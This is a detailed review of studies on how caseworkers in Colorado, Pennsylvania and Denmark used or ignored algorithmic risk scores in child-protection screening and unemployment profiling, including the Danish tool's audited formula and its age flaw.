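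The findings on investigations are also uncertain. In the control group, Black children with below-median scores were 60 percentage points more likely to be investigated than other children with such scores. With the tool, the two rates were similar. But the trial included only 170 Black children, and some groups in this comparison contained as few as 23. The size and significance of the change depend on the method. Across all scores, the estimated drop for Black children was 13 percentage points, with a wide margin of error.

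The evidence is stronger that relying on the algorithm alone would have led to investigations of significantly more Hispanic and low-income children than staff investigated when working without it. Staff in Allegheny County likewise offset a disparity in the scores.

### What teams said in Douglas County

Maria Fitzpatrick, Katharine Sadowski and Christopher Wildeman ran the other Colorado trial, in Douglas County. They randomly assigned access to the score by team rather than by household. Grimon and Mills point out that a family could therefore change groups when someone reported it again, which makes longer-term effects harder to trace. Access made teams slightly more likely to investigate high-risk reports but no less likely to close low-risk ones.

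The county also let researchers film the meetings. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, analysed transcripts of 41 meetings, covering 207 reports. Only some of these reports went to teams that could see the score. The recordings date from soon after the tool was introduced, so they show people getting used to it.

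A team first reviewed the family's records and the new report, discussed what to do, and reached an initial view before opening the score. Staff often had a number in mind by then, and sometimes they made a game of guessing the score. The whole process took about 12 minutes on average.

When the score fitted their decision, the teams accepted it and moved on, and the researchers never saw anyone question it. Scores near the middle frustrated people, since they had to choose between investigating and closing. One caseworker called them "useless", and another said of a 12, "I don't know what that means." The screen also showed what share of children with each score later entered foster care, which would have explained what the number meant, but the teams talked only about the score.

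When the score differed from their own judgment, staff usually explained it away. They argued that it gave too much weight to old events or to something like a parent's drinking, or that it left out context. One team closed a report of suspected neglect despite a score of 19, reasoning that the child had food and soap and had got home safely from school.

This looks like selective adherence, which researchers have also tested for in the laboratory. But some of the objections were sound. The score left out the current allegation, so a team would be right to disregard a low score for a child with no history and a fresh injury. Staff also explained some scores incorrectly, attributing them to a parent's criminal record, which this tool did not use. Their three hours of training had not covered the technical details, and some admitted that they had not read the materials.

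Eiermann and colleagues found only two decisions that changed because of a high score. In one, a team had planned to close a report of physical abuse that lacked important details. After seeing a score of 16, a caseworker argued that the uncertainty about the child's cuts was a reason to investigate. In the other, the team had planned to close a report of sexual abuse because the child already had an open referral. After seeing a score of 20, the team contacted the colleagues handling that referral and proposed combining the two.

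The two changes do not imply a rate of two in 207, because the paper does not give the number of reports with a score. The participants also knew that researchers were watching. Eiermann and colleagues found no association between higher scores and more investigations, which they take as confirmation that the tool rarely changed minds. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because Grimon and Mills also found no association in their county, with or without the tool, and still found signs that the tool had changed which children got a visit.

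### Scores in the morning but not the afternoon

Another large county in the western United States introduced a risk score in December 2021. Because of a technical constraint, teams could see the score in morning meetings but not in afternoon ones. This created something close to an experiment, which Haim and Vaithianathan (2026) used in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* to study the score's effects. Vaithianathan led the development of the Allegheny and Colorado tools, so this is not an outside evaluation.

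Access to the risk score reportedly reduced investigations of low-risk children without reducing them for high-risk ones. Investigations in the lowest-risk category fell by 4 to 6 percentage points, depending on the adjustments used, but the fall was not statistically significant when all adjustments were included. The effects faded over time, even though teams consulted the score more often. Staff may have already learned from the score, or they may have opened it without paying much attention.

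The design has serious problems. According to the abstract, the paper compares how morning and afternoon decisions each changed after the launch, but according to the limitations section, unreliable timestamps made this impossible. The comparison was needed because the two sessions differed in ways that had little to do with the score. After the launch, morning teams investigated 48 percent of children and afternoon teams 37 percent, although the average risk score was the same. Taken at face value, these figures suggest that seeing the score increased investigations, the opposite of the paper's main finding.

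In the paper's own analysis of access, the share of children sent to a less intrusive type of assessment fell by about 3 percentage points, so the claim that access moved cases toward it is also doubtful.

One part of the study avoids the morning and afternoon problem. The screen coloured each score by risk category, so two children with almost identical predicted risk could appear in different colours. Haim and Vaithianathan compared children just above and just below each boundary. Crossing from orange to red, the highest category, made both an investigation and the more formal type of assessment more likely. Most of the other boundaries made no difference, and at the lowest one the investigation rate unexpectedly fell. The red label seems to have influenced some decisions even though the county attached no instruction to it. This resembles Albright's finding about bail judges and fits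 the Douglas County teams' interest in extreme scores.

Haim and Vaithianathan write that a risk score may have no effect if staff are free to ignore it, but that enforcing it takes away some of their discretion. They suggest that agencies consider investigating high-risk cases by default and requiring written reasons for overriding that default.

### Signs of greater deference

In a newer trial, staff decisions moved closer to the risk scores. Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026), in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, studied 4,752 child referrals in Northampton County over 14 months. Supervisors there decide which cases need closer scrutiny, and the trial gave some of them a score alongside the usual records. With the score, the children at highest predicted risk received more services and more foster placements, while little changed for the others. Later reports of maltreatment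 also fell, and the researchers found no evidence that racial disparities widened.

Supervisors who moved towards the score weren't necessarily rubber-stamping it, since they still had the case records and may have used them. The fall in later reports suggests that the change did some good. But reports may also have fallen because children in foster care were no longer living at home, where a neighbour or teacher might have worried about them.

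Wu's *Routinized Deference* (2025) is much more pessimistic. It uses national child-protection records from 2010 to 2023 to compare counties that adopted predictive screening tools with counties that had not. After adoption, the share of investigations that confirmed maltreatment (the substantiation rate) fell by about 15 percent. The number of investigations did not rise, and each took about a week longer. The substantiation rate fell only in cases reported by professionals, whose reports are usually confirmed more often.

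Wu argues that staff under time pressure default to the algorithm's recommendation and do less analysis themselves. The trends are worrying, but they are only indirect evidence of deference, because a county's substantiation rate doesn't record what score a caseworker saw or whether the caseworker followed it. The rate could also have fallen for other reasons. A score that predicts removal over two years may direct visits to families with long histories, even when investigators cannot confirm the latest allegation. A county might also have changed its standards of proof or types of assessment around the time it bought the tool.

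### How a score can matter without changing a stated decision

The Colorado results seem to conflict. Access to a score apparently kept children out of hospital in the county Grimon and Mills studied, while in Douglas County it changed two decisions in filmed meetings. Timing explains part of the difference. Teams in Douglas County opened the score after forming a view, so its influence was visible only if they reversed themselves, which people dislike doing in front of colleagues. In Grimon and Mills's county, teams saw the score before the main discussion, so it could affect which questions they asked, and they had no earlier decision to reverse.

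A tool can also change which families are investigated without changing how many. Suppose two children both score 12. Without the score, a team investigates the first and closes the report on the second. With it, the team spends longer on the new allegation, and instead investigates the second child and closes the report on the first. The number of investigations and the investigation rate at a score of 12 stay the same, and the change would not appear in a log of agreements and overrides.

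Grimon and Mills estimate that the tool kept about 20 children out of the worst 1 percent for harm. Roughly 2,300 children were in the group whose teams had access to the score, and about 700 of them were investigated. If every investigation redirected to a different child spared one child, teams needed to redirect only 20, or 3 percent. If only one in five spared a child, they needed to redirect 100, or one in seven. An observer could easily miss 20 redirected investigations. Redirecting 100 would mean a substantial change in how teams worked, which would be hard to reconcile with the Douglas County transcripts if teams there had used the score in the same way.

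Some effects also don't appear in the recorded decision. When the Douglas County team contacted colleagues about an open referral, it changed what happened to a child, but a database might show only that two reports were merged.

Differences in measurement do not fully explain the studies' conflicting results. Three of the studies looked at how access to scores changed decisions at different score levels. Grimon and Mills found no increase in investigations of high-scoring children, the Douglas County trial found a slight increase, and Baron and colleagues found more placements and services for the highest-scoring children. The Northampton supervisors may have responded more because they were making a different kind of decision, but the two Colorado trials both concerned initial screening and still got different results.

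The studies disagree most about what investigators find. In Grimon and Mills's trial, investigators found more injured children when teams had the score, whereas in Wu's national data they confirmed less maltreatment after counties adopted a tool. An injury is not the same as a substantiated allegation, but better-targeted visits should normally find more of both. The randomised trial is the stronger evidence for the effect of the tool it tested in that county. Its teams discussed every case together, knew that the score left out the allegation, and had no default to follow. Staff in many of the counties in the national data may have had none of these advantages.

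## Denmark's decision support for reports about children

In Allegheny County, a software fault showed how screeners treated wrong scores. A Danish tool inspired by Allegheny's can be checked differently, because auditors obtained and published its formula. Anyone can calculate the score a particular child would have received and consider whether a caseworker could have recognised a bad score.

### A first assessment within 24 hours

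Danish schools, hospitals and other public bodies have a legal duty to report concerns about children. Municipalities must decide within 24 hours of receiving a report whether the child is in immediate danger. They then have up to four months to investigate whether the family needs help. In 2019, municipalities received 138,088 reports about 79,024 children, roughly 6 percent of all children in the country (Hansen, Sinatra and Sekara, 2024, *Failing Our Youngest*).

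Researchers at VIA University College and TrygFonden's Centre for Child Research at Aarhus University built a tool called Decision Support to help with the first assessment of a report. Two municipalities, Silkeborg and Hjørring, tried it on 208 cases from November 2018 to February 2019. Social workers saw a score from 1 to 10 on a green-to-red scale. The tool did not recommend specific actions, so, as in Colorado, social workers strictly speaking had nothing to override.

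### How the formula works

The developers trained the model on about 120,000 reports from 2014 and 2015. They began with almost 300 variables and kept nine. For each one, the model takes the child's value, subtracts the average, divides by the standard deviation (a measure of how much the values vary) and multiplies by a weight. It then adds the nine results to a constant:

raw score = 0.1175 + the sum of weight × (value − average) ÷ standard deviation.

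The first three columns of figures below come from the audit. The last column is calculated from them and shows how much the raw score changes with one more year, report or placement, or with a "yes" to a yes-or-no item.

| Variable | Weight | Average | Standard deviation | Change in raw score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child's age in years | 0.0541 | 9.6308 | 4.8251 | +0.0112 |
| Earlier reports, past 90 days | 0.0122 | 0.4919 | 1.0474 | +0.0116 |
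| Earlier reports, past 180 days | 0.0472 | 0.7724 | 1.4455 | +0.0327 |
| Report of a crime by the child (yes/no) | 0.0068 | 0.0130 | 0.1131 | +0.0601 |
| Report of physical or sexual abuse (yes/no) | 0.0212 | 0.0208 | 0.1428 | +0.1485 |
| Report of a parent's substance abuse (yes/no) | 0.0245 | 0.0616 | 0.2403 | +0.1020 |
| Interventions, past 180 days | 0.0116 | 0.0306 | 0.1790 | +0.0648 |
| Placements outside the home, past year | −0.0002 | 0.0251 | 0.1777 | −0.0011 |
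| Placements outside the home, past five years | 0.0094 | 0.0680 | 0.3364 | +0.0279 |

Social workers never saw the raw score. The tool converted it using these cut-offs, rounded here to four decimals:

| Score shown | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest raw score | 0.0094 | 0.0421 | 0.0649 | 0.0879 | 0.1103 | 0.1312 | 0.1450 | 0.1863 | 0.2367 | no limit |

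If every variable except age is zero, a child's raw score is −0.0354 plus 0.0112 for each year of age. A one-year-old gets −0.0242, which the tool shows as a 1, and a sixteen-year-old gets 0.1440, shown as a 7. An allegation of physical or sexual abuse in the report adds 0.1485 to both raw scores, which gives the one-year-old 0.1242, a 6, and the sixteen-year-old 0.2924, a 10.

So a baby reported as abused gets a lower score than a sixteen-year-old whose first report is about skipping school, because the formula counts an allegation of abuse about as much as 13 years of age.

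The example assumes that "earlier reports" excludes the report being assessed. The audit's charts include that report, which would raise the abused one-year-old's score from 6 to 8 and leave the teenager's at 10. A case from the pilot suggests that the tool excluded it. A two-year-old reported for suspected neglect scored 1, but would have scored 2 if that report had been counted.

### What a caseworker would have to know

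A social worker looking at the one-year-old's score of 6 knows the child's age and the allegation, but not how the formula used them. To see that the 6 is misleading, she would have to know that the model lowers the score for young children, and by how much, and that the score ranks the child against reported children of all ages rather than against other babies. A clean record also lowers the score, although a baby has had little time to build up a record. An allegation of neglect adds nothing to the score.

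The developers chose cut-offs that put a tenth of the predictions at each score, so a 10 means only that the child is in the top tenth. The top tenth starts at a raw score of 0.2367. The raw score roughly estimates probability, though it does so poorly at the bottom of the range, where it falls below zero. A child with a bright red 10 might therefore have about a one-in-four chance of the outcome the model predicts.

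This makes the errors harder to catch than Allegheny County's, where the original records often held the facts missing from the calculation. In the Danish example no facts are missing, and rereading the file would not show why the score is low. The file would still give the social worker good reasons to worry about the baby and to disagree with the score, but each disagreement would look like an ordinary difference of opinion about one child. The age pattern appears only when someone compares many scores or reruns a case with a different age, as some Allegheny screeners did with other details.

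The model may nevertheless have predicted its chosen outcome reasonably well. Hansen and colleagues had no access to the training data, but they note that Danish authorities receive more reports about older children and place more of them outside the home. However, the developers later reported that most removals happen in the teenage years or shortly after birth. A formula that adds the same amount for every year of age cannot fit a risk that is high for both newborns and teenagers, and it gives newborns the lowest scores.

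### The audit's other findings

The model counted a child as maltreated if the report was followed within 180 days by a placement outside the home, a new report of a severe kind, or a preventive measure. In Danish law, preventive measures range from placement to practical help for the family or a place in a youth club. The documentation did not make clear which ones the developers had used, so the model may have counted some children as maltreated because of measures that few people would call evidence of maltreatment, such as a place in a youth club.

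Social workers themselves decide on placements and preventive measures. If one of them intervened because of a high score, the intervention would count as proof that the score was right. Hansen and colleagues call this self-validation, and it would make any later evaluation of the tool hard to trust.

The auditors also found data leakage. Information from the test data had reached the training process because the developers standardised the variables before splitting the data into training and test sets. The auditors warn that such flaws can greatly inflate measured performance. With around 120,000 reports, though, the averages and standard deviations would have been almost the same either way, so this leak probably did little damage. A bigger obstacle was that the developers declined to share their code or the evaluation results. The only performance figure the auditors had was for an earlier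 version. Given one child with the outcome and one without, that version ranked the child with the outcome higher about 75 percent of the time.

One of the less serious inconsistencies identified in the audit is that a placement in the past year lowers the score while one in the past five years raises it. A recent placement counts as both, and the net effect is still an increase. The effect of age is far more serious, and it is the main reason Hansen and colleagues give for urging municipalities not to use the tool.

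### How social workers used the score

Thirteen social workers took part in the pilot, according to *Developing a statistical model for assessment of referrals of children at risk* (2022). They rated each child's risk, saw the tool's score and then rated the risk again. They did this only after they had finished handling the case, so the score could not affect what happened to the family.

Seeing the score led social workers to change their rating in 21 percent of cases, or about 44 of the 208. The other 79 percent include cases in which the social worker already agreed with the tool and cases in which she rejected its score, so the 21 percent figure does not give an override rate.

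The audit describes two cases. For the two-year-old with the score of 1, the social worker had given a 9 and kept it. In the other case, a sixteen-year-old was suspected of a crime. The social worker first gave a 4, saw that the tool gave a 10, and raised the rating to 8. The formula gives a 9 to any sixteen-year-old reported for a crime, even with no history, and a single other report in the previous three months makes it a 10. A social worker who knew this might have given the tool's score less weight.

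These two cases fit the pattern in Allegheny County, where screeners compensated mainly for scores that were too low. But there are only two, they were picked because they were striking, and nobody outside the municipalities knows the children's circumstances.

Part of the disagreement came from the scale. About half of the social workers' final ratings were a 5, 6 or 7, and the social workers rarely used the extremes. The tool's cut-offs were meant to spread children evenly from 1 to 10. Even if a social worker and the tool had ranked every child in the same order, they would often have given different numbers. A social worker who changed a rating from 4 to 8 may have changed her mind about the child, or may just have adjusted to how the tool used the scale.

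In interviews, the social workers said they could use help with the volume of reports but were wary of a single score. They first ask whether the child is safe now, and then what will happen in the long run if the family gets no help. The 24-hour deadline applies to the first question, but the tool's six-month predictions relate to the second.

### The developers' case for a better model

The developers always presented the score as support for a decision. *Projektbeskrivelse for forskningsprojektet Underretninger i Fokus*, TrygFondens Børneforskningscenter's description of the follow-up project, advises against tying fixed rules to particular scores, because the social worker will always know more than the tool. The first risk listed in the centre's *Bilag C til konsekvensanalysen Mitigerende foranstaltninger*, an annex to the project's data-protection assessment, is that decisions become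 automatic in practice. The annex proposes training and transparency as remedies.

They also rebuilt the tool. The new version predicts placement outside the home within a year. It compares each child with others in the same age group, which deals with the old version's worst fault. It also shows the social worker which information went into the score and how much each item affected it.

Rosholm, Bodilsen and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive risk modeling for child maltreatment detection and enhanced decision-making*, tested related models on past records. They started with 195,639 reports from April 2016 to December 2017 and kept the 173,044 with usable data. The models predicted whether the authorities would remove the child within four months, which happened after 3.6 percent of reports. When comparing a child who was removed with one who was not, the best model gave the removed child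 the higher score 87 percent of the time, or 86 percent using only the kind of information caseworkers have. Children with high scores also later had more criminal charges, mental illness and school absence, even when the authorities had not intervened.

To compare the model with caseworkers, the study counted a caseworker's decision as a mistake if the authorities did nothing for four months and then intervened during the following eight. By this definition, caseworkers were wrong in 15.2 percent of the cases they had left alone. According to the paper's table, the model would have given about 30 percent of these cases a score of 9 or 10. The introduction states that the share is more than 60 percent, but that figure applies only to children whom the authorities later removed.

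Based on rough estimates from the same table, about 160 of every 1,000 reports that led to no help within four months would have had a score of 9 or 10. Acting on those scores would have meant responding to about 50 cases in which the authorities later intervened and 110 in which they did not. The model would not have flagged about 100 other cases, with lower scores, in which the authorities also intervened later.

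If caseworkers had offered help in all 160 cases, about three in ten of the offers would have gone to a family that got help later anyway. Making all those offers could well be worth it, since an offer of support does much less harm than an unnecessary removal, and caseworkers could also treat a high score only as a reason to look more closely. But three in ten is a much weaker result than the 60 percent figure suggests. The definition of a mistake is also questionable, because a family's situation can get worse after a sound decision not to intervene. Rosholm and colleagues call their evidence preliminary, and they did not test how caseworkers would decide when shown the score.

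### Why the trial on live cases never happened

The plan was to run a second pilot, this time in real casework, and then answer that question with a larger trial that assigned use of the tool at random.

In February 2020, outside lawyers pointed out that the project lacked certain legal analyses. The researchers stopped work with the municipalities and commissioned a review from the law firm Poul Schmith. The firm found the project lawful, according to TrygFondens Børneforskningscenter's *Baggrund for juridiske analyser* (2022). A separate impact assessment concluded that the families in the first pilot should have been told that researchers were using their data. The project informed them afterwards.

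Independent legal experts then raised a more basic objection, that the tool looks up the same facts about a family whatever the report is about. The developers saw this consistency as a strength, but Danish authorities are supposed to judge which information each case calls for. Running the tool on every report could therefore mean examining some families more closely than the law allows.

Poul Schmith disagreed and saw no need to change the tool. But it added that nobody had yet put the criticism in writing, so it could not rule out that a more specific version would change its view. In June 2022 the project team dropped its plan to test the tool on live cases. TrygFondens Børneforskningscenter's *Notat om ændringer i projekt Underretninger i fokus* (2022) gives legal caution as the main reason and lack of time as the other. The team believed it had to test the tool before a new Children's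 Act took effect, which it expected in April 2023, and it could not settle the legal question by then. The note does not mention the flaws in the original formula.

### Gladsaxe, Copenhagen and the idea of discretion

Gladsaxe, a municipality near Copenhagen, had a more ambitious plan to find children at risk before anyone reported them. *Algorithmic constructions of risk* (Ratner and Elmholdt, 2023) describes a model that would have combined 44 indicators from nine data sources, including parents' unemployment, health data and missed dental appointments. A social worker would have contacted the families it flagged and offered voluntary help. The plan required an exemption from data-protection law, which the government refused after a controversy in the national media.

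The Gladsaxe plan would have made it harder for social workers to disagree with the algorithm. Social workers in Silkeborg and Hjørring could compare the score with a report from a teacher or doctor. In Gladsaxe, the flag itself would have been the reason for opening the file, and much of the data used to produce it came from departments whose records social workers could not normally see.

Copenhagen's project was closer to ordinary casework. The city receives just under 15,000 reports a year, and in 2020 it was testing a tool for judging how urgent each one was (Jørgensen, *Beslutningsstøttesystemer på børn- og ungeområdet*).

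*Decision support and algorithmic support* (2024) analyses three tools for Danish municipalities and finds that their makers meant to standardise casework, give decisions a more objective basis and remove bias. These aims imply that discretion is mainly a source of inconsistency. One social-work researcher on the Decision Support project told Ratner and Elmholdt, of what people call discretion, that "in reality, it's guesswork", because caseworkers have so little to guide them when a report arrives. Yet the same project relied on social workers' discretion to correct the score by noticing whatever the data had left out. The two ideas are compatible if caseworkers are inconsistent in general but good at spotting particular errors, though the pilot was too small to show whether they are.

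### Where the project ended

After 2022 the researchers turned to surveys and to workshops in which social workers would try the tool on invented cases. Some of them also studied how placement decisions vary, in *Variation in decision-making on out-of-home placements in child and family welfare services* (Villumsen, Poulsen and Rosholm, 2025). The project was due to finish at the end of 2024. By 2026 the entry for *Ethical considerations in research when building predictive risk* (2024) in a Danish university's research register listed the project as completed.

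The decision-support project ended without a test on live cases. Rosholm and colleagues wrote in 2024 that Danish child-protection staff were not using predictive risk models in their decisions. Ratner and Joergensen report that other Danish public bodies have also postponed AI projects or stopped them, often because they lacked a legal basis.

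## Denmark's profiling of the unemployed

Danish job centres used a profiling tool on live cases from July 2015 to March 2022, unlike the Danish child-protection tool, which was never used on them. Profiling means sorting jobseekers by their predicted risk of long-term unemployment, usually to allot support. Denmark had introduced an earlier statistical profiling model in 2004. The newer tool changed what some jobseekers did, but most caseworkers seem to have ignored it.

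### A survey, a decision tree and a warning

*Job Search, Overoptimism and Statistical Profiling* (Harmon, Mahlstedt and Rasmussen, 2024) describes the first version of the profiling tool, which the national employment agency ran until August 2017. People claiming unemployment insurance registered on a public website, which offered them a voluntary 12-question survey about their education, their job search and how soon they expected to find work. About 40 percent answered. The agency combined the answers with its own records and ran them through a single decision tree, a series of checks in which each result determines the next check. The tree labelled people high-risk if it predicted that they would be unemployed for at least 26 weeks.

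As soon as people finished the survey, the agency showed those it had labelled high-risk an on-screen warning that others like them had found it harder than most to get a new job. It advised them to plan their next steps with their caseworker. The caseworker also saw the label, but it did not require any action, so caseworkers had nothing to override, as with the Colorado scores.

The agency wanted to correct jobseekers' optimism about how soon they would find work. Among those just too young to receive the warning, 48.5 percent expected to find work within three months, but only 31 percent did. Only 2 percent expected to need more than six months, but 40 percent still had no job by then.

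### What happened at the age cutoffs

Harmon and colleagues estimated the tool's effect by comparing people just above and just below the tree's age cutoffs, a method economists call a regression discontinuity design. For example, the high-risk label applied from age 29 to people who had trained in health care and had not worked in the past year, so a similar person a few weeks short of 29 got no warning. On average, people on either side of a cutoff should otherwise be alike, so a sudden jump in outcomes there is probably an effect of the tool. Comparing everyone who got the warning with everyone who did not would reveal little about that effect, because the people who got it were likely to struggle anyway.

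Ignoring age, the tree divides jobseekers into 27 groups. In 19 of them, the label depended on age. The researchers excluded 12 of these that had very few people near a cutoff and one made up entirely of people of non-Danish origin, which left six groups with cutoffs at 28, 29, 54 and 56.

Six months after the survey, people just above a cutoff were 6.8 percentage points less likely to be receiving unemployment benefits (p = 0.004), a difference of about 16 percent of the sample average of 42.7 percent. The estimate is the same when the comparison is limited to people within 75 weeks of a cutoff, but it is less certain. The more cautious 90 percent interval then runs from a 10-point fall to a 5-point rise.

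People can leave benefits without finding a job, and the four groups in the study left in different ways. The table shows changes in percentage points after six months, and an asterisk marks results significant at the 5 percent level.

| Group | People | On unemployment benefits | In paid work | Other changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men in their late twenties | 454 | −29.7* | +14.2 | Education benefits +6.8* |
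| Women in their late twenties | 823 | −4.6 | −9.4 | Parental leave +5.9*, neither job nor benefits +9.5* |
| Men in their mid-fifties | 3,629 | −1.9 | −5.5 | Sickness benefits +3.5, neither job nor benefits +4.5 |
| Women in their mid-fifties | 3,557 | −8.9* | +5.3 | Little change |

Harmon and colleagues conclude that the warning made young men and older women search harder, and discouraged young women and older men. The evidence for harder searching is weak because none of the changes in paid work is statistically significant. A weakness of the parental leave result is that young women just above the cutoffs happened to be 8 percentage points more likely to be expecting a child when they took the survey (p = 0.08). The study adjusts for this, but the group is small.

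### Whether caseworkers responded

The jobseeker's warning and the caseworker's label began at the same age, so the cutoffs alone cannot show which one mattered. Harmon and colleagues offer two reasons to think it was the warning. One is a 2021 study by the agency, in which most caseworkers said the risk assessment did not influence their counselling. This evidence is indirect because it relies on caseworkers' own accounts, and the agency had revised the model by then.

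The other is a test of what caseworkers did. Harmon and colleagues looked at how often caseworkers met jobseekers over six months and whether the jobseekers joined a training or activation programme. Neither changed significantly at the cutoffs. For people in their mid-fifties, the margins of error make it unlikely that the label led to much more than half an extra meeting. The test is less precise for programmes and could have missed an increase of 7 percentage points among older men and a larger one among young people.

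The test also cannot detect a change in what caseworkers said at the meetings. The warning included an instruction for jobseekers to discuss their plans, so part of the effect may have come from conversations they started. Even so, the effect most likely came through the jobseekers.

A tool can label every claimant it assesses without changing how caseworkers handle any of the cases. The agency's usage figures would have given a different impression, because they would have shown that the tool assessed about 40 percent of new claimants and that caseworkers received a label for each. Outcome figures could have been even more misleading. The warning made people leave benefits sooner, and a manager could easily have credited caseworkers with using the label well.

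Caseworkers may not have lost much by ignoring the high-risk label. Harmon and colleagues applied the tree to 7,930 people who became unemployed before the warnings began. About 51 percent of those it labelled high-risk were still on benefits after 26 weeks, compared with 44 percent of the rest. The label explained 0.5 percent of the variation in who stayed on benefits, while jobseekers' own predictions of when they would find work explained 2.8 percent. The sample included only people within six years of a cutoff, and the tree may have done better across all claimants. But for people like these, a caseworker could learn more by asking how soon they expected to find a job, so ignoring the label was not clearly algorithm aversion.

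### The revised model and its abolition

In *Auditing Risk Prediction of Long-Term Unemployment* (2022), Seidelin, Moreau and colleagues examined the agency's algorithm in dialogue with the agency. They found that the formal documentation did not match the code used to tune the model. The model relied on jobseekers' own estimates of how long they would be out of work, which the auditors called subjective. It also used a person's "origin", and the documentation did not consider the possible implications of using personal characteristics.

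The objection to subjective estimates is debatable, given how well jobseekers' guesses did compared with the first model's label. The use of origin is more troubling. Harmon and colleagues' diagram of the first tree shows that origin alone could change a jobseeker's label. Two 40-year-olds might each have lost a job in trade, received no unemployment benefits in the past year, and spent less than a quarter of the past five years on public benefits of any kind. The tree would label the one of Danish origin low-risk and the one with a non-Western immigrant background high-risk. A caseworker who saw only the label could not have known that origin made the difference.

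The agency abolished the risk assessment in March 2022, two months after the audit appeared. Harmon and colleagues give the date but no reason. The timing does not show that the audit or the caseworkers' indifference caused the decision, though both would have been good reasons for it.

### What caseworkers keep out of the file

Ethnographic studies help explain why a prediction might be of little use to caseworkers. In *We Would Never Write That Down*, Petersen, Christensen and colleagues (2021) observed and interviewed seven caseworkers in a large job centre in the Copenhagen region, whose clients received cash benefits rather than unemployment insurance. The study shows what the centre's prediction tool would have been missing, but it cannot show caseworkers ignoring the tool, which was still in development.

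Caseworkers had to put most of these clients into one of two legal categories. People who could take a full-time job within three months were "ready to work", and the others were "ready for activation measures", such as courses. Caseworkers needed documents, often medical ones, to move someone into the second category. One man was still classified as "ready to work" after eight years without a job, and his caseworker assumed that some paperwork was missing.

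The caseworkers therefore added their own categories. They called clients "light" or "heavy" depending on how far from a job they seemed, and described people waiting for documents as "coming" members of the second group. These labels affected how caseworkers treated clients. One "heavy" client found it hard to get up in the morning. The law required her to apply for two jobs a week, but her caseworker asked for two in a fortnight, expecting a sanction to make her worse.

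Caseworkers did not record the labels, partly because clients had the right to read their files. They also worried that outsiders would misunderstand a label, or that it would stick after the person had changed. One caseworker took over a client whom a colleague had described as aggressive and did not find him aggressive at all. When the tool's developers looked for the reasons people had left a category, the most common entries were "other" and "change to other match group".

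A model trained on those files would learn to treat the man with eight years of unemployment as ready to work. A caseworker who already thinks of a client as "heavy", and knows why, gains little from a high-risk label. But the secrecy also harms clients, because caseworkers still pass labels like "heavy" to each other by word of mouth, and clients can't challenge descriptions they haven't seen.

Caseworkers also sometimes record things that are not quite true. Flügge and colleagues describe a caseworker who registered a woman as on sick leave so that she could concentrate on treatment for cannabis use, which was not in itself a legal ground for exempting her from job-search rules. A model using this record would treat her as ill.

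Caseworkers can also have goals other than the outcome the model predicts. The University of Copenhagen's *Researchers take a stand on algorithm design for job centers* reports researchers' objection that employment is not the only relevant goal for people out of work. The caseworker who reduced the "heavy" client's applications was trying to keep her from breaking down, and a forecast of whether she would have a job in six months would not have helped with that.

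### The advice caseworkers wanted

Flügge and colleagues found that caseworkers struggled to understand the prediction of long-term unemployment and were unsure of its value, but were not hostile to algorithms in general. At the workshop, caseworkers voted on decisions about an invented jobseeker with arthritis and early signs of depression. Twenty of 21 accepted algorithmic advice on whether to ease her into an internship, though none wanted the algorithm to decide. On whether to move her to a less demanding internship, 13 accepted advice and seven wanted no algorithm involved.

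They saw advice partly as a way to win arguments, such as persuading a manager to pay for a medical report or a jobseeker to accept an internship. Wanting advice for this purpose could encourage selective adherence. The votes are weak evidence, since only nine or ten of the participants had worked in a job centre. In later interviews, caseworkers described complications that the workshop had missed. For example, asking for medical records had looked like a simple decision, but a jobseeker might take the request as a sign of distrust.

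A general dislike of new technology doesn't seem to explain the indifference either. In a randomised trial at a Danish unemployment insurance fund, *Creating a workforce of fatigued cynics* found no evidence that introducing an algorithmic tool made staff more cynical or tired of change.

### The ASTA toolbox in daily use

Job centres can also buy predictive tools from private companies. In their master's thesis, *A case study of the practical use of a case management system*, Hertz and Zoorob (2022) studied one called ASTA at a job centre for university graduates. The Danish company Schultz sells it as an add-on to Fasit, the case-management system used in about two-thirds of the country's job centres. ASTA can summarise a jobseeker's recent activity before a meeting, match a CV to job adverts, and predict the risk of long-term unemployment, though this job centre had postponed the risk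 module.

Caseworkers opened the summary but often had to check it elsewhere. It calculated average weekly applications without deducting holidays, so a diligent jobseeker could look idle, and it listed only the five latest applications. Caseworkers went back to the full log in Fasit, and several kept their own notes in another program. Schultz had promised fewer clicks, but one caseworker said she still had to open the log. A count of how often staff opened ASTA would have recorded use even when they had to check the summary elsewhere.

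Caseworkers also interpreted the numbers using knowledge that was not built into ASTA. One explained that a biochemist should be applying for jobs far from Copenhagen, because the industry hardly exists in the city, while a nurse has no need to. Another rejected a job that ASTA had matched to a client because he knew she was retraining for different work.

Schultz describes the risk module as a starting point for conversation, and its product owner said that a 50 percent risk means "I actually don't know". Caseworkers, who had not used the module, expected it to have more influence than that. One feared that a high-risk result would prejudice him before he met the client, and another said that without knowing the reason for the result she would just go looking for the risk. Hertz and Zoorob also summarise *Are You Green?* (2022), in which caseworkers who did have risk categories found that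 these did not match their experience of who found work quickly, and sometimes could not explain why a client was high-risk.

This is a legal problem because Danish caseworkers must be able to explain their reasoning. In *Decision-supporting algorithms in the public sector*, Næsborg-Andersen, Hammerslev and Ullits argue that caseworkers increasingly rely on algorithms that prioritise output over reasoning. A caseworker who cannot explain a risk label has good reason to leave it out of the written decision, even if it influenced her.

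## Employment services in Poland and Sweden

In Poland and Sweden, profiling tools recommended a level of support for each jobseeker, whereas Danish caseworkers saw a risk label that required no action. Polish and Swedish caseworkers who disagreed with a recommendation had to override it, so both countries have an override rate, though each is hard to interpret.

### Poland's three profiles

Polish job centres used a profiling tool from 2014 to 2019. Money for training and subsidised jobs was scarce, and in 2011 fewer than 13 percent of registered jobseekers got a place on any such programme. The law gave priority to groups at risk, but these made up around 90 percent of the unemployed, so caseworkers had to choose among them. According to *What Makes an Ideal Unemployed Person?*, the official case for the tool was that it would standardise assessments across the country and make spending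 more rational.

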